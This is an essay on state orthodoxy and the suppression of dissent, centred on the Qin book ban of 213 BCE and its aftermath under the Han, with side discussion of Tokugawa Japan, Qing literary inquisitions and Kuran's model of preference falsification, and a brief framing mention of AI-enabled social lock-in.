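# State Orthodoxy and the Suppression of Dissent in Imperial China and Tokugawa Japan, and What They Suggest About AI

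## What state orthodoxy is and how to judge whether it lasted

A state orthodoxy is a set of teachings that a government endorses and expects its subjects to accept, or at least not to contradict. The teachings can be religious, as when a king makes one church official, or philosophical, or little more than an approved account of how the ruling family came to power. Governments have promoted orthodoxies through schools, examinations and public ritual, and have defended them by burning books, interrogating suspects and punishing authors' families.

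Much-studied attempts at state orthodoxy include those of China's Qin dynasty in the third century BCE, Japan's Tokugawa rulers from the early seventeenth century, and China's Qing dynasty between 1661 and 1788. All three ended. Since 2008 several writers have argued that artificial intelligence could remove the weaknesses that ended such control and so cause lock-in, in which some important feature of society becomes very unlikely ever to change. The strength of that argument depends partly on what the older attempts achieved.

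### The three governments

Qin was one of several kingdoms that fought over northern and central China until its king conquered the last of his rivals in 221 BCE and took the title of First Emperor (Qin Shi Huang). His chancellor, Li Si, was one of the thinkers later called Legalists, who held that a ruler should govern by fixed laws, rewards and punishments rather than follow the moral example of ancient kings. In 213 BCE the emperor banned books that praised the kingdoms he had defeated, along with much of the older literature that scholars used to criticise the present. The dynasty fell by 206 BCE, and the Han dynasty replaced it.

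The heads of the Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 as shoguns, military rulers who governed in the name of an emperor with little power. Beneath them, regional lords ran their own domains. Catholic missionaries had worked in the country since 1549. In 1614 Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the line, outlawed Christianity and expelled its priests. By then perhaps two percent of the population had adopted the religion, according to the historian Peter Nosco (1993, in *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition*). The ban covered Christian clergy, rites, images and membership. Officials enforced it through Buddhist temple registers and a test in which people had to step on Christian images. It lasted until 1873, when the Meiji government, which had succeeded the Tokugawa, dropped it.

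The Qing rulers were Manchus, a people from the northeast who took Beijing in 1644 and governed a far larger Han Chinese population until 1912. Many Han scholars had served the previous dynasty, the Ming, or came from families that had. The Qing emperors worried about writing that cast doubt on their right to rule, above all histories of the Ming and of the Manchu conquest. Between 1661 and 1788, mostly under the Kangxi, Yongzheng and Qianlong emperors, officials prosecuted people for what they, their relatives or their clients had written, printed or kept. Historians call these prosecutions literary inquisitions. The largest book ban took place during the compilation of the Complete Library (*Siku quanshu*), an imperial collection that the Qianlong Emperor began to assemble in 1772 and that was meant to preserve the whole of Chinese learning. Its editors catalogued more than 13,000 titles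 and banned roughly 3,000 of them, according to *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (Bai, Jia and Yang, 2024).

The Qin emperor targeted books, the Tokugawa targeted a religion, and the Qing targeted particular sentences about one dynasty, so a single verdict on "censorship" in the three cases is unlikely to mean much.

### Reading, conduct and belief

Orthodoxy literally means right opinion, and heterodoxy means other opinion. *Heterodoxy in Late Imperial China*, a collection of essays, defines its subject as dissent that challenges the premises of a culture's established norm. *Heterodoxy, Heteropraxy, and History*, a review of the collection, points out that a book about heterodoxy ends up defining orthodoxy too, since a view is heterodox only in relation to what people at the time considered orthodox. Similarly, an official who has to decide which books to burn also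 has to decide, often for the first time and in some detail, what the approved view is.

A state can maintain an orthodoxy through examinations and ritual as well as prohibition. For centuries, Chinese men who wanted a government post sat examinations on the Confucian classics, a group of ancient texts on ethics, ritual and history. Historian Thomas Wilson's *The Ritual Formation of Confucian Orthodoxy and the Descendants of the Sage* describes how this bound hundreds of thousands of educated men to the court and regulated what counted as acceptable knowledge of those texts. It also describes a second channel, state ritual, particularly the official cult of Confucius. A candidate who spends fifteen years memorising the approved commentary has no time to study an unapproved one, so no one needs to police his reading.

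Examinations, rituals and bans act on different things, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

1. What is available to read. Officials can confiscate books, destroy printing blocks and stop imports.
2. What people say and do. Officials can require an oath, a ceremony or a registration, and can punish a remark.
3. What people privately believe.

Outward conformity means saying and doing what the state requires, whatever one privately believes. Nosco, writing on Japan, also separates what people do or say from what they think or believe. A man can attend every required ceremony and pray to a forbidden god at home. A woman can own a banned history, never mention it, and think it false. A third person may sincerely believe the official history because he has never had access to another, in which case control over reading has shaped his belief without anyone threatening him.

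Judging an orthodoxy's success depends partly on how much the government cared about belief. Historians of late imperial China have argued for decades over whether the state, when it reformed popular religion, cared about doctrine or only about the correct performance of rites (orthopraxy). If a government wanted quiet subjects and got them, private disbelief was not a failure by its own standard, though it may matter a good deal to what happens once the government weakens.

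### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly misstating one's real view because of social or political pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of it to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In the model each person has a private preference *x*, the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference *y*, the position she displays. Both run from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. She chooses *y* to make her total satisfaction *V* as large as possible:

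*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(1 − |*x* − *y*|)

*R* stands for reputation, the rewards and punishments for being known to hold *y*. Each side rewards its own, so *R* grows with the share of people who already publicly support the side she picks. *N* stands for integrity. It is highest when *y* equals *x* and falls as the two move apart, because pretending is unpleasant. Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that people would rather be honest about their preferences, and that how unpleasant it is to falsify them varies with the person and the setting. He leaves the political outcome itself out of the formula because one ordinary person's declaration barely affects it, so she takes it as given.

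A person who detests the official teaching has *x* = 1. If she speaks out, she keeps her integrity but has the support of only a small, frightened opposition. If she conforms, she loses her integrity but has the good opinion of nearly everyone. She conforms whenever doing so gains her more in reputation than it loses her in integrity. Harsher punishment increases the reputational gain from conforming but does not change *x*.

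Each person therefore has a tipping point, the amount of open dissent she must expect to see before she will join it. Suppose ten villagers all dislike an official cult. One will say so even if nobody else does. Two will speak up once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. The first villager speaks, nobody follows, and a visiting inspector reports that the village is loyal except for one dissenter. Now suppose that one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, while everyone's opinion of the cult stays the same. She joins the first villager, which makes two dissenters. That brings in the villager who still needs two, which makes three, and so on until all ten have spoken.

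Kuran's historical evidence is largely a set of failed forecasts. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to put out the fire. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) extended the argument to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of the system "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising. The important point for a historian is that the dissenters didn't know how many of them there were, so even a diary or private letter describing the mood of the country may be wrong.

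Much of the evidence for hidden dissent surfaces after a regime has fallen, and a population that had honestly changed its mind within a few months would have looked much the same to a foreign embassy as one that had been hiding its dissent. Many who conformed presumably believed what the authorities taught, and many others had no strong view.

The model also fits Qin China or Tokugawa Japan less neatly than it fits 1979 or 1989. It has two parties competing for power, but a farmer with a forbidden faith may not care who governs. More seriously, it treats private preferences as fixed, which is reasonable over one winter but much less so over two centuries. Kuran argues elsewhere, as he notes in *Now out of Never*, that falsification distorts public discussion, which in turn changes what people privately think. Parents who pretend to believe for safety, and who think it too dangerous to tell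 their children they are pretending, may raise sincere believers.

### Four measures of success

To last, a ban has to interrupt transmission, the passing of a text or belief to the next generation. Four measures together give a fair picture of whether a ban did so.

The most concrete test is whether the forbidden texts survived. A work may survive in full, in quotations that other authors copied before it vanished, or only as a title in an old list. A text that left no trace can't be counted, so any survival rate covers only the works we have heard of. A surviving copy may also have sat unread for a hundred years, so survival doesn't show that people at the time could read the text.

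Prosecutions leave records, but their number is an ambiguous measure of whether public dissent stopped. A fall has at least three possible explanations: fewer people dissented, dissenters became more careful, or officials lost interest. A rise is just as ambiguous. It also matters whether people gave up more than the law required, avoiding permitted speech or writing because they feared it might be punished. Lawyers and economists call this a chilling effect, and a ban that produces a strong one may need very few trials.

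The hardest thing to establish is whether private belief was passed down. Researchers can compare a prayer recited in 1600 with the version descendants recited in 1900, or check whether a community kept its feast days. For the Japanese Christians, Nosco sets a doctrinal standard, which is that a Christian believes the tenets of either the Apostles' or the Nicene Creed. Another scholar might reasonably use baptism, or a community's own sense of who its ancestors were. Nosco thinks that even good evidence about professed belief can't settle what people believed in their hearts, and that the question has no final answer. Researchers still have evidence of varying strength about words, rites, and what people did once it was safe to choose.

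The last measure is whether the effect outlasted enforcement. Bai and colleagues suggest that when the censors' power wanes, interest in the forbidden subjects may have died out along with the supply of books, making the loss permanent, or there may be a revival. To tell which happened, one needs to know when enforcement really ended, since officials may stop applying a law long before anyone repeals it. One also needs some idea of what would have happened without the ban, because doctrines and literary fashions also fade on their own. Bai and colleagues address this by sorting Chinese books into fifty traditional subject categories and comparing heavily banned categories with lightly banned ones, before and after the ban. The comparison is sound only if the two groups followed similar trends before the ban, so Bai and colleagues check whether they did.

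The same regime can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. For example, a government might silence every public critic but fail to destroy any important book.

### The sources and their biases

The main written source for the Qin is a court history by Sima Qian, a Han official who wrote more than a century after the events. Court historians like him worked under the dynasty that had replaced the one they described, and a new dynasty benefits if its predecessor is remembered as tyrannical.

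Archaeologists have since recovered manuscripts on bamboo, wood and silk from ancient Chinese tombs and wells. These are especially valuable because no later editor has altered them. But organic material survives only in unusual soil, often waterlogged, and wealthy families chose what went into their graves, so the finds overrepresent certain regions and those families' tastes.

Registers are the typical source for Tokugawa Japan. They cover nearly everyone, but they record what a household had to declare. Nosco (2007), in *The Experiences of Christians During the Underground Years and Thereafter*, explains that everyone had to register with a Buddhist temple from the mid-seventeenth century. A secret Christian therefore appears in the registers as a Buddhist. Interrogation records correct this only in part. Nosco observes that historians learn about people who keep religious secrets only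 when somebody breaks the secrecy, so the best-hidden communities are the least likely to appear in the record.

Book catalogues let researchers count published titles. Bai and colleagues use one that lists over 161,000 titles for the years 1662 to 1949, but its compilers, who worked between 1992 and 2009, could list only books that had survived. If frightened owners burned risky books, the catalogue will understate publishing in the risky categories and make the ban look more effective than it was. Bai and colleagues tested for this by checking whether heavily censored categories are missing more of their known earlier editions. They found no systematic relation, but they call the evidence only suggestive because it, too, is limited to books with at least one surviving edition.

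Researchers can use modern surveys to test whether people's answers vary with how harshly a regime once treated the place where they live. But respondents are answering a stranger under today's government, and they may falsify their preferences as their ancestors did. A list experiment can partly solve this problem. Pollsters show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many he agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without revealing which individuals hold it. The method needs a large sample and respondents who trust that the interviewer wants only the count.

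## The Qin book ban of 213 BCE

Most of what is known about the Qin ban comes from Sima Qian, a Han court historian who wrote his *Records of the Historian* (*Shiji*) between about 104 and 91 BCE, perhaps working partly from drafts left by his father. He describes a quarrel at a banquet in 213, an order to burn books, and the killing of some 460 people the following year. The order is probably genuine, but the stories around it are more doubtful.

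### The quarrel at the banquet

The quarrel was over how to govern conquered land. The Zhou kings, whose dynasty preceded the Qin, had granted territories to relatives and loyal ministers, who ruled them as lords. The First Emperor divided his empire into commanderies and counties and sent officials to run them. In 221 BCE the chancellor Wang Wan had proposed bringing back regional lords in the more distant territories. Li Si, then a junior minister, opposed him and won.

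Eight years later, at a state feast, a court official named Zhou Qingchen praised the emperor for abolishing the old kingdoms. Chunyu Yue, an erudite (*boshi*) from the conquered kingdom of Qi, objected. Erudites were scholars who advised the court on ritual and precedent. He argued that the Shang and Zhou dynasties had lasted more than a thousand years because their kings gave land to sons and brothers, who could come to their aid. The emperor's own sons were commoners, he warned, so nobody could rescue the dynasty if a powerful minister turned on it. He said he had never heard of anything that lasted without following traditional practice, and he called Zhou Qingchen a disloyal flatterer.

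The emperor asked his ministers to debate the point. In Sima Qian's account, translated in *The Legalist Policies of the Qin*, Li Si, now chancellor, answered that the ancient dynasties had not copied one another, because times had changed. He then proposed the ban, and the emperor approved it.

### The order

Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, translates the order in full. It had these provisions:

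1. Government archives had to burn all historical records except those of Qin.
2. Anyone outside the erudites' office who owned copies of the *Songs*, the *Documents* or the writings of the "hundred schools" had to take them to the governor and military commandant of his commandery, who would burn them.
3. Anyone who dared to discuss the *Songs* and *Documents* would die in the marketplace.
4. Anyone who used the past to criticise the present would die together with his clan.
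5. Officials who knew of an offence and failed to prosecute it would share the offender's punishment.
6. Anyone who had not burned his books thirty days after the order would receive a tattoo and a sentence of hard labour as a wall-builder.
7. Books on medicine, divination and horticulture were exempt.
8. Anyone who wanted to study the law would learn it from officials.

The *Songs*, also known as the *Odes*, is an anthology of ancient poems. The *Documents* is a collection of speeches traditionally attributed to early kings and their ministers. Educated men quoted both as authorities on how to govern. The "hundred schools" were the rival thinkers, including the followers of Confucius, who had competed for rulers' attention in the centuries of war before 221 BCE.

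Li Si treated the histories more harshly than the classics. The clause on historical records applied inside government offices and made no exception for the erudites, so if officials obeyed it, the state would lose its own copies of the chronicles that the defeated kingdoms had kept. Erudites could still legally read the *Songs* and *Documents*, though private teachers could not.

The penalties were harsher for using a banned book to criticize the emperor than for keeping one. A man who kept his *Songs* past the deadline had his face marked, while one who cited the ancient kings to show that the emperor governed badly was executed along with his family. The clause on officials' liability comes directly after the two speech offences and before the thirty-day deadline, so Li Si may have meant it mainly for officials who overheard talk and kept quiet. It gave every clerk a strong reason to report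 a borderline remark, since he could be executed for his silence if a superior later judged the remark criminal.

### Li Si's reasoning

Li Si argued that before unification, when many lords competed and nobody could bring order to the world, scholars of every school talked about the past in order to damage the present. Now the emperor had settled right and wrong for everyone and established a single authority. But men who had studied privately still judged each new law by what their teachers had taught them, silently at court and aloud in the streets. Disagreeing with the ruler made a man famous, so ambitious men looked for grounds to disagree and gathered followers by doing it. Unless the emperor stopped this, Li Si warned, his power would decline and factions would form beneath him.

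Li Si used "private learning" (*si xue*) to mean any learning acquired outside the state's supervision, whatever its content. Even a teacher who praised loyalty and obedience to parents could be dangerous, because his pupils would judge the emperor's laws by a standard the emperor had not issued. Tong (2023) notes in *The Reformation of Social Order in the Qin Empire* that the values in the forbidden books were often close to those in approved works. On this view, the regime objected to the books' ancient setting and literary polish, which lent authority to anyone who could use them.

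The weak step in Li Si's argument is his claim that books produce criticism. People complain about conscription without having read anything, and a peasant, Chen She, began the revolt of 209 BCE that led to the dynasty's fall. Still, he was right that critics at court argued from precedent, as Chunyu Yue had just done.

Tong traces the policy to Han Fei (d. 233 BCE), a Legalist thinker whom later writers describe as Li Si's fellow student. In "Five Parasites", which the First Emperor reportedly admired, Han Fei described a well-run state as one without literature on bamboo slips, where the law is the only instruction and officials are the only instructors. Li Si's clause on learning the law from officials repeats this almost word for word. Elsewhere Han Fei wrote that the best way to stop treachery was to forbid it in people's hearts, the next best in their speech, and the last in their acts.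 Li Si complained of men who criticised the law in their hearts, but he set penalties only for what people owned, said or failed to report.

He also stopped short of what Han Fei wanted, since the erudites kept their posts and libraries. Tong argues that the court kept them because it needed specialists for its rituals and people who understood the traditional ritual language it used in its propaganda.

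### A genuine order in a doubtful story

Sima Qian served Emperor Wu of Han, whom he had reason to resent, and historians have long suspected that he partly modeled his portrait of the First Emperor on Wu. Pines (2014), in a review of *The Stele Inscriptions of Ch'in Shih-huang*, calls the reliability of the whole narrative "bitterly disputed". Tong (2021) finds two convictions in Sima Qian's account of the Qin collapse: that the dynasty fell because it broke with traditional practice, and that its ministers did not give honest advice and its emperors did not take it. In that account, Chunyu Yue makes both points in consecutive sentences six years before the collapse, and the emperor ignores him. The speech fits Sima Qian's thesis so well that historians have good reason to be wary of it.

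Tong mainly argues that Li Si's reply joins two texts of different origin. In the opening part, Li Si attacks Chunyu Yue and scholars who admire antiquity. He is introduced simply as "the Chancellor Li Si", and he uses words such as *yu* (foolish) that officials rarely used in administrative writing except to belittle themselves. He is then introduced again, this time as "your servant", who "braves death to report", the salutation that Qin officials reserved for memorials to the emperor. A petition follows, then the emperor's one-word approval. Excavated Qin ordinances have the same layout.

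The legal vocabulary of the second part also fits its date. The punishment of tattooing plus wall-building appears at least 84 times in four collections of legal manuscripts from the Qin and early Han. The Han abolished tattooing and other corporal punishments in 167 BCE, and the phrase appears nowhere else in Sima Qian's long book except in a repeat of this same order. The formula for sharing an offender's punishment occurs 44 times in those manuscripts and only here in Sima Qian. A forger who knew Qin paperwork could in principle have reproduced this language, but Tong points out how hard that was. In the *Document of Zhao Zheng*, a Han manuscript about the Qin emperors, a supposed imperial decision includes a phrase from private letters that no one used when addressing the throne.

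The order is probably authentic, but the banquet is much less certain. If Tong is right, Sima Qian or someone before him combined an order that had no context with an anecdote on a similar theme. That would explain why, in the received text, Li Si denounces the erudites and a few lines later lets them keep their books. Tong adds in a 2023 article that erudites had little influence on policy. In 219 BCE the emperor asked seventy classicists and erudites how to perform a sacrifice on Mount Tai, found their proposals impractical, and used a Qin rite. One erudite's complaint therefore seems unlikely to have caused a policy on this scale. But a chancellor who already wanted to ban private learning could have used an erudite who annoyed the emperor in public as a pretext.

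One of the recovered ordinances contradicts another of Sima Qian's stories. In his account, a storm delayed the emperor near the shrine of a mountain god, and in revenge the emperor had Mount Xiang stripped of its trees. In the ordinance, the emperor climbs the mountain, admires its trees and forbids anyone to cut them down. The manuscript's origin is uncertain because it belongs to a collection that looters probably took from a tomb before the Yuelu Academy bought it, but Tong considers it authentic on physical grounds.

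Sima Qian is not the only source for the ban itself. Decades before him, Jia Yi, a Han official born in 201 BCE, wrote that the First Emperor had burned the writings of the hundred schools to keep the people ignorant. Older men at the Han court had lived under the Qin and could have contradicted Jia Yi.

### Discussing or whispering

Most translators, including Tong, read the third clause as punishing discussion of the *Songs* and *Documents*. In 2022 a philologist examined the significant uses of its verb, *ouyu*, in texts up to the Song dynasty (960–1279) and argued that it means to whisper, often with a hint of plotting or bad manners. People in these texts whisper in camp, at court or in the street, but no other passage uses the verb with a topic, so "whisper about the *Songs*" would be unique. On this reading, Li Si made furtive talk a capital crime in itself, because the regime took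 it as sufficient proof of rebellious intent.

The two book titles would then be a copyist's mistake. The character for "documents" (書) looks much like the character for "those who" (者), which would naturally end a clause about whisperers. A scribe who misread 者 as 書 would have produced a puzzling phrase about whispering documents, and he or a later scribe would have added "songs" to make the familiar pair.

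The best support comes from Sima Qian. When Liu Bang, the future founder of the Han, entered the Qin heartland, he promised its elders relief from harsh laws under which slanderers were executed with their families and whisperers were executed in the marketplace. Liu Bang did not mention the classics. An early commentator also explained the Qin clause as a ban on gathering to talk, which the emperor imposed for fear of slander. However, no known text preserves the intermediate stage with "documents" alone, so the emendation rests on usage and on the resemblance between two characters.

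The emendation affects how we judge what the Qin wanted. If it is correct, the order did not impose the death penalty for talking about poetry, and we no longer have to explain why mentioning a book was punished more harshly than owning it. The order would also have restricted people's ability to find out how many others shared their discontent, which is decisive in Kuran's model.

### The killings of 212 BCE

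Later Chinese writers call the First Emperor's crimes *fenshu kengru*, "burning the books and burying the Confucian scholars." *Burying the Scholars Alive* (Neininger 1983) disputes the second half of this charge.

Sima Qian's own version concerns magicians. The emperor had paid some of them large sums to find an elixir of immortality. After the two best-paid magicians fled and he heard that others were spreading rumours, he ordered an investigation. The suspects accused one another. He picked out some 460 who had broken his prohibitions, had them killed in the capital, Xianyang, and announced the killings throughout the empire as a warning. His eldest son, Fusu, protested that these men all followed Confucius and that such severe punishment would cause unrest. The emperor sent him to the northern frontier.

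Neininger argues that the victims were magicians, and that only Fusu's remark links them to Confucius in the story. Earlier writers do not mention any martyrs. Lu Jia, who had lived under the Qin, does not mention them in the tract he wrote for the first Han emperor on why it fell. Jia Yi even tried to explain why no scholar at the Qin court had protested, writing that anyone who spoke sincerely would have died before the words took shape in his mouth. He could have cited 460 scholars dying for their teaching if he had known of such an event.

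According to Neininger, the legend then grew by stages. He attributes its invention to Kong Anguo, a descendant of Confucius whom Sima Qian consulted, and whose preface to the *Documents* linked the burning of books with the killing of Confucians. In Wei Hong's version, from the first century CE, the emperor has pumpkins grown in winter in a warm valley, summons about seven hundred scholars to debate how this is possible, and buries them under earth released by a hidden mechanism. A little later, the sceptic Wang Chong counted 467 victims. He accepted that the emperor had buried Confucians but thought it dishonest to claim that he did so to wipe out the *Songs* and *Documents*. On the burial itself, Neininger notes that *keng* can mean a pit, but that Sima Qian uses the verb for trapping and killing, often of armies.

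Lu Jia's silence is weak evidence against the killings, because he does not mention the book burning either, which Neininger accepts as real. The text we have of Lu Jia is also a reconstruction that an editor published in 1502. Most modern scholars regard the preface under Kong Anguo's name as a forgery from several centuries after his death, and if they are right, the legend's inventor is unknown. Sima Qian calls the victims *zhusheng* ("masters" in Neininger's translation), the same word Li Si uses at the start of his reply for scholars who study the past, so some of the 460 may well have been both classicists and dabblers in magic. Even with these objections, Sima Qian still describes a purge over fraud and rumour, unconnected to the possession of books, and the claim that the victims were buried alive still came later. Tong records that some historians doubt the event altogether.

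### Classical learning at the Qin court

Between 219 and 210 BCE the First Emperor toured his new territories and set up seven stone inscriptions praising his rule, most of them on mountains. The sinologist Martin Kern's *The Stele Inscriptions of Ch'in Shih-huang*, the book that Pines reviews, is a study of them. Sima Qian can hardly have invented the inscriptions, because one of the seven is missing from his history and survived by another route, so historians can use them to check his account. According to Kern, the inscriptions use the language of the *Songs* and of older ritual texts on bronze, and praise virtues such as filial piety that later generations considered Confucian.

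Kern concludes that the policy of 213 nationalised learning by suppressing private teachers and strengthening the erudites, many of whom were classicists (*Ru*, often translated as "Confucians"). He thinks these men probably also edited the classics. They may have helped shape a chapter of the *Documents* in which the sage king Shun tours his realm, since it supplied an ancient precedent for the First Emperor's tours.

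The inscriptions are limited evidence for this argument because six of the seven predate the ban. Only the last, which the emperor set up at Kuaiji in 210, shows the court using the classical style afterwards. Sima Qian provides some further evidence that the office of erudite survived. He writes that the Second Emperor consulted about thirty erudites when the revolt broke out in 209, and again ignored their advice. Pines has also argued, in an earlier book that Tong quotes, that Li Si's aim was institutional, since he proposed no reprisals against his opponents at court. The order did not punish Chunyu Yue for his speech.

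Pines nevertheless finds Kern's picture of relations between the classicists and the regime too favorable. The ban hurt many classicists, perhaps most, and some court erudites too. Copies of the banned books were safe in Xianyang, but that made little difference to a private teacher in the east. Kong Fu, an eighth-generation descendant of Confucius, joined Chen She's rebels and died in their service.

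### How much burned

Orders from the Qin capital reached remote places. In 2002 archaeologists found more than 38,000 wooden slips and tablets at Liye, a Qin county seat in what is now Hunan. One tablet, described by Zheng (2024), lists the new regime's changes to official terms. A government that could tell clerks in the far south which words to write could presumably tell them which books to collect. Its law was also reaching further into households. Qin officials had once refused to hear a child's or servant's charge that the head of the household had killed or maimed another member, but Tong finds that the regime dropped this rule, probably shortly before 221 BCE.

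That is evidence that the Qin state could have searched for banned books, but not that it did. Tong's case that the order is genuine rests on its wording and layout, as no copy of it or record of a trial under it has been excavated. This absence doesn't mean much yet, because by 2017 the excavators had published only about 6,000 pieces from Liye.

The tombs are no easier to interpret. Venture (2016), in a review of *Qin jiandu heji*, a new edition of texts from seven Qin tombs, lists laws, divination manuals, calendars, letters, maps and a ghost story. This selection is weak evidence that people obeyed Li Si, even though it includes exempt subjects and lacks the *Songs* and *Documents*. The oldest texts date from about 307 BCE, and the richest tomb, Shuihudi 11, belonged to a local official who died around 217, before the ban. Officials like him were buried with texts they had used at work.

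The ban came closest to wholesale destruction with the chronicles of the conquered kingdoms, which officials had orders to burn even in the archives. It prohibited private possession of the classics and the philosophers but kept official copies. ChinaFile's *A Revolutionary Discovery in China* reports that modern historians question how many books the Qin burned. Han scholars had a motive to exaggerate the losses. Neininger describes one group who claimed to have received Confucius's true meaning by word of mouth, a claim that carried more weight if fire had ruined the written record. That motive doesn't show that little burned, and no one has an inventory from before 213 that could settle the question.

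Officials had about four years to carry out the order before the revolt of 209 BCE, but the law against owning the books stayed in force until the Han repealed it in 191 BCE.

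## What survived the Qin ban and what the Han did instead

Rebel armies reached Xianyang while the ban was still law. In 206 BCE Xiang Yu, who commanded the strongest of them, killed the last Qin ruler and set fire to the palaces, which burned for three months according to Sima Qian. The erudites' library, the only legal collection of the *Songs* (or *Odes*), the *Documents* and the philosophers' writings, presumably burned too. If so, the fire may have destroyed more texts than the ban did, since by then fewer copies survived elsewhere to replace them.

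This is an inference, because Sima Qian doesn't mention books in his account of the fire. He does write that Xiao He, an official who served the future founder of the Han, had already carried off the Qin's laws, maps and registers, which a new government would need. The Qin's own annals also survived, since Sima Qian could consult them a century later.

Emperor Hui of Han repealed the ban in 191 BCE, twenty-two years after Li Si proposed it. A student who was twenty in 213 BCE was forty-two by the repeal, so people who had memorized a text before the ban were still young enough to teach it.

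### Which texts came back

Sima Qian writes that the *Songs* and *Documents* reappeared because many people had kept them at home. The chronicles of the conquered states perished, he says, because only the Zhou royal house had stored them and because the Qin burned them most thoroughly for their mockery of Qin. He twice calls the loss a pity. He had only the Qin annals to work from, and they did not give the days and months of events.

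The Han recovered the *Documents* through Fu Sheng, a former Qin erudite. Emperor Wen (r. 179–157 BCE) searched the empire for someone who had mastered the book and heard of him. Fu Sheng was too old to travel, so the court sent an official named Chao Cuo to study with him. In Sima Qian's account, Fu Sheng had hidden his copy in a wall and fled during the wars, and when he returned, several dozen chapters were lost and 29 remained.

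Brooks (2018), in *The Shu*, doubts the story that Fu Sheng hid the text in a wall. He thinks it developed to suggest that Fu Sheng's set had once been longer, which would make the set agree with a longer version that turned up later. In the sceptic Wang Chong's version, Fu Sheng took a hundred chapters into the mountains. Liu (2020), a modern retelling in *History's Mysteries*, has a scholar recite the text from memory. The more useful detail may be that the emperor wanted someone who could work on the *Documents*, not just someone who owned a copy. The speeches are in archaic prose, so a household could have kept the book for decades without anyone there being able to explain it.

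The *Songs* came through the ban best. Ban Gu, who wrote the official history of the Former Han in the first century CE, says that all 305 poems survived because people recited them and did not rely only on written copies. The *Changes*, a divination manual, was exempt from the ban, and Ban Gu says people kept teaching it without a break. It later became one of the most revered Confucian classics.

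Later writers blamed the Qin for more and more. Nishiyama's *秦焚書の變遷* (2014), a Japanese study of how accounts of the book burning changed, compares Jia Yi and Sima Qian with authors from the end of the Former Han onwards. Sima Qian and Ban Gu both blame the decline of ancient court music on a fashion for vulgar tunes and don't mention the burning. Ying Shao reused Ban Gu's passage at the end of the second century CE and added a clause about the "brutal Qin". After him, most writers held that the Qin had destroyed the old music, and some that it had burned a *Classic of Music*. Nishiyama suggests that scholars increasingly saw themselves as victims once Confucian learning had become official. Their estimates of the damage are therefore poor evidence.

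### Counting copies

A little probability makes Sima Qian's explanation more precise. Suppose that a book exists in *n* copies and that each copy has the same probability *p* of being destroyed, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them perish is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − *p*ⁿ

If officials are extremely thorough and *p* is 0.95, each copy has only a one in twenty chance of surviving. A book with 10 copies then has about a 40 percent chance of surviving, and a book with 100 copies has about a 99.4 percent chance. With 1,000 copies, *p* has to be about 0.9993 for officials to have even a fifty-fifty chance of eliminating the book.

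Nobody knows how many copies of the *Songs*, or of any conquered kingdom's chronicle, existed in 213 BCE, so the figures are only an illustration. But they show that two books can fare very differently even when officials search equally hard for both.

The weak assumption is that copies are destroyed independently, since copies in the same building burn together. If a hundred copies lie in five archives, and each archive burns with probability 0.95, the chance that any copy survives falls from 99.4 percent to about 23 percent, the same as for five single copies. The court chronicles were in roughly this position. They were kept in a few archives by the same officials who were ordered to burn them, so *p* was probably higher too. Private owners of the *Songs* lived in scattered houses and decided separately whether to obey. Even their decisions were not fully independent, because one public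 execution could frighten a whole county into burning its books. But an owner who heard that his neighbours had burned theirs might also have taken more trouble to hide his own.

The formula also describes a single moment, but a text on bamboo lasts only if people keep recopying it. A ban that stopped all copying for a century might succeed without any searches. The Qin ban lasted only twenty-two years, and officials could not find the *Songs* in the memory of people who knew it by heart and could write it out again.

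Two chronicles that survived help test the explanation. The *Spring and Autumn Annals* is a chronicle of Lu, the home state of Confucius. His followers believed he had edited it and used it for teaching, so copies existed outside the archives. A chronicle of the state of Wei survived because someone had buried a copy in a tomb, where robbers found it around 280 CE.

### Memory or writing

How much memory helped the classics survive depends on how people used them before the Qin, which specialists dispute. The sinologist Martin Kern argues in *The Cambridge History of Chinese Literature* that quoting the *Songs* was mainly an oral practice. Texts were written on bamboo, which was bulky, or silk, which was expensive. No source from before the Qin unification describes the classics circulating in writing, and in the old histories' many scenes of noblemen quoting poems, nobody consults a text.

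In *Writing Early China*, Shaughnessy (2023) rejects this argument. He points to some 300,000 inscribed slips unearthed in nearly every province over the last 120 years. Many are government records, such as those from Liye, and Kern accepts that officials wrote such things. But Shaughnessy replies that writing out a poem took the same skill and equipment as writing a report. He adds that thousands of slips from before the Qin unification, including parts of the *Songs* and other classics, have emerged in the last twenty years or so.

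Kern's point about the noblemen is weaker than it looks, since a diplomat quoting a poem at dinner would hardly have read it from a scroll, even if he had learned it from one. The manuscripts prove that written copies of the *Songs* existed, but not that most people learned the poems from them. Shaughnessy himself accepts that there was a lively oral culture. Sima Qian credited the survival of the texts to copies in private houses and Ban Gu credited it to recitation, and both could easily be right. The *Songs* rhyme and the *Documents* mostly don't, which could explain why the poems survived whole while the speeches may have lost chapters.

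### The quarrel over the Old Texts

Fu Sheng's *Documents* was written in the reformed Qin script, and scholars came to call such versions New Text. Old Text versions were in earlier scripts. In the second century BCE, a prince in Lu pulled down part of Confucius's old house to enlarge his palace and reportedly found Old Text books inside a wall, including a *Documents*. Confucius's descendant Kong Anguo deciphered it and obtained more than ten chapters that Fu Sheng's version lacked. Ban Gu writes that a witchcraft scandal at court kept Kong's text from receiving an official teaching post.

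At the end of the first century BCE the palace librarian Liu Xin wrote to the official teachers to demand recognition for the Old Text versions of the classics. He claimed that when the Han began, the empire had no book except the *Changes*. This claim helped his case, because the rediscovered texts were more valuable if the Qin had badly damaged the classics. His opponents also had an interest in the dispute, since their posts depended on the New Texts. Brooks considers the discovery of the *Documents* in the wall inherently dubious. Nishiyama finds that almost no early account describes anyone hiding the wall books from the Qin, and that Ban Gu does not give this as the reason they were there.

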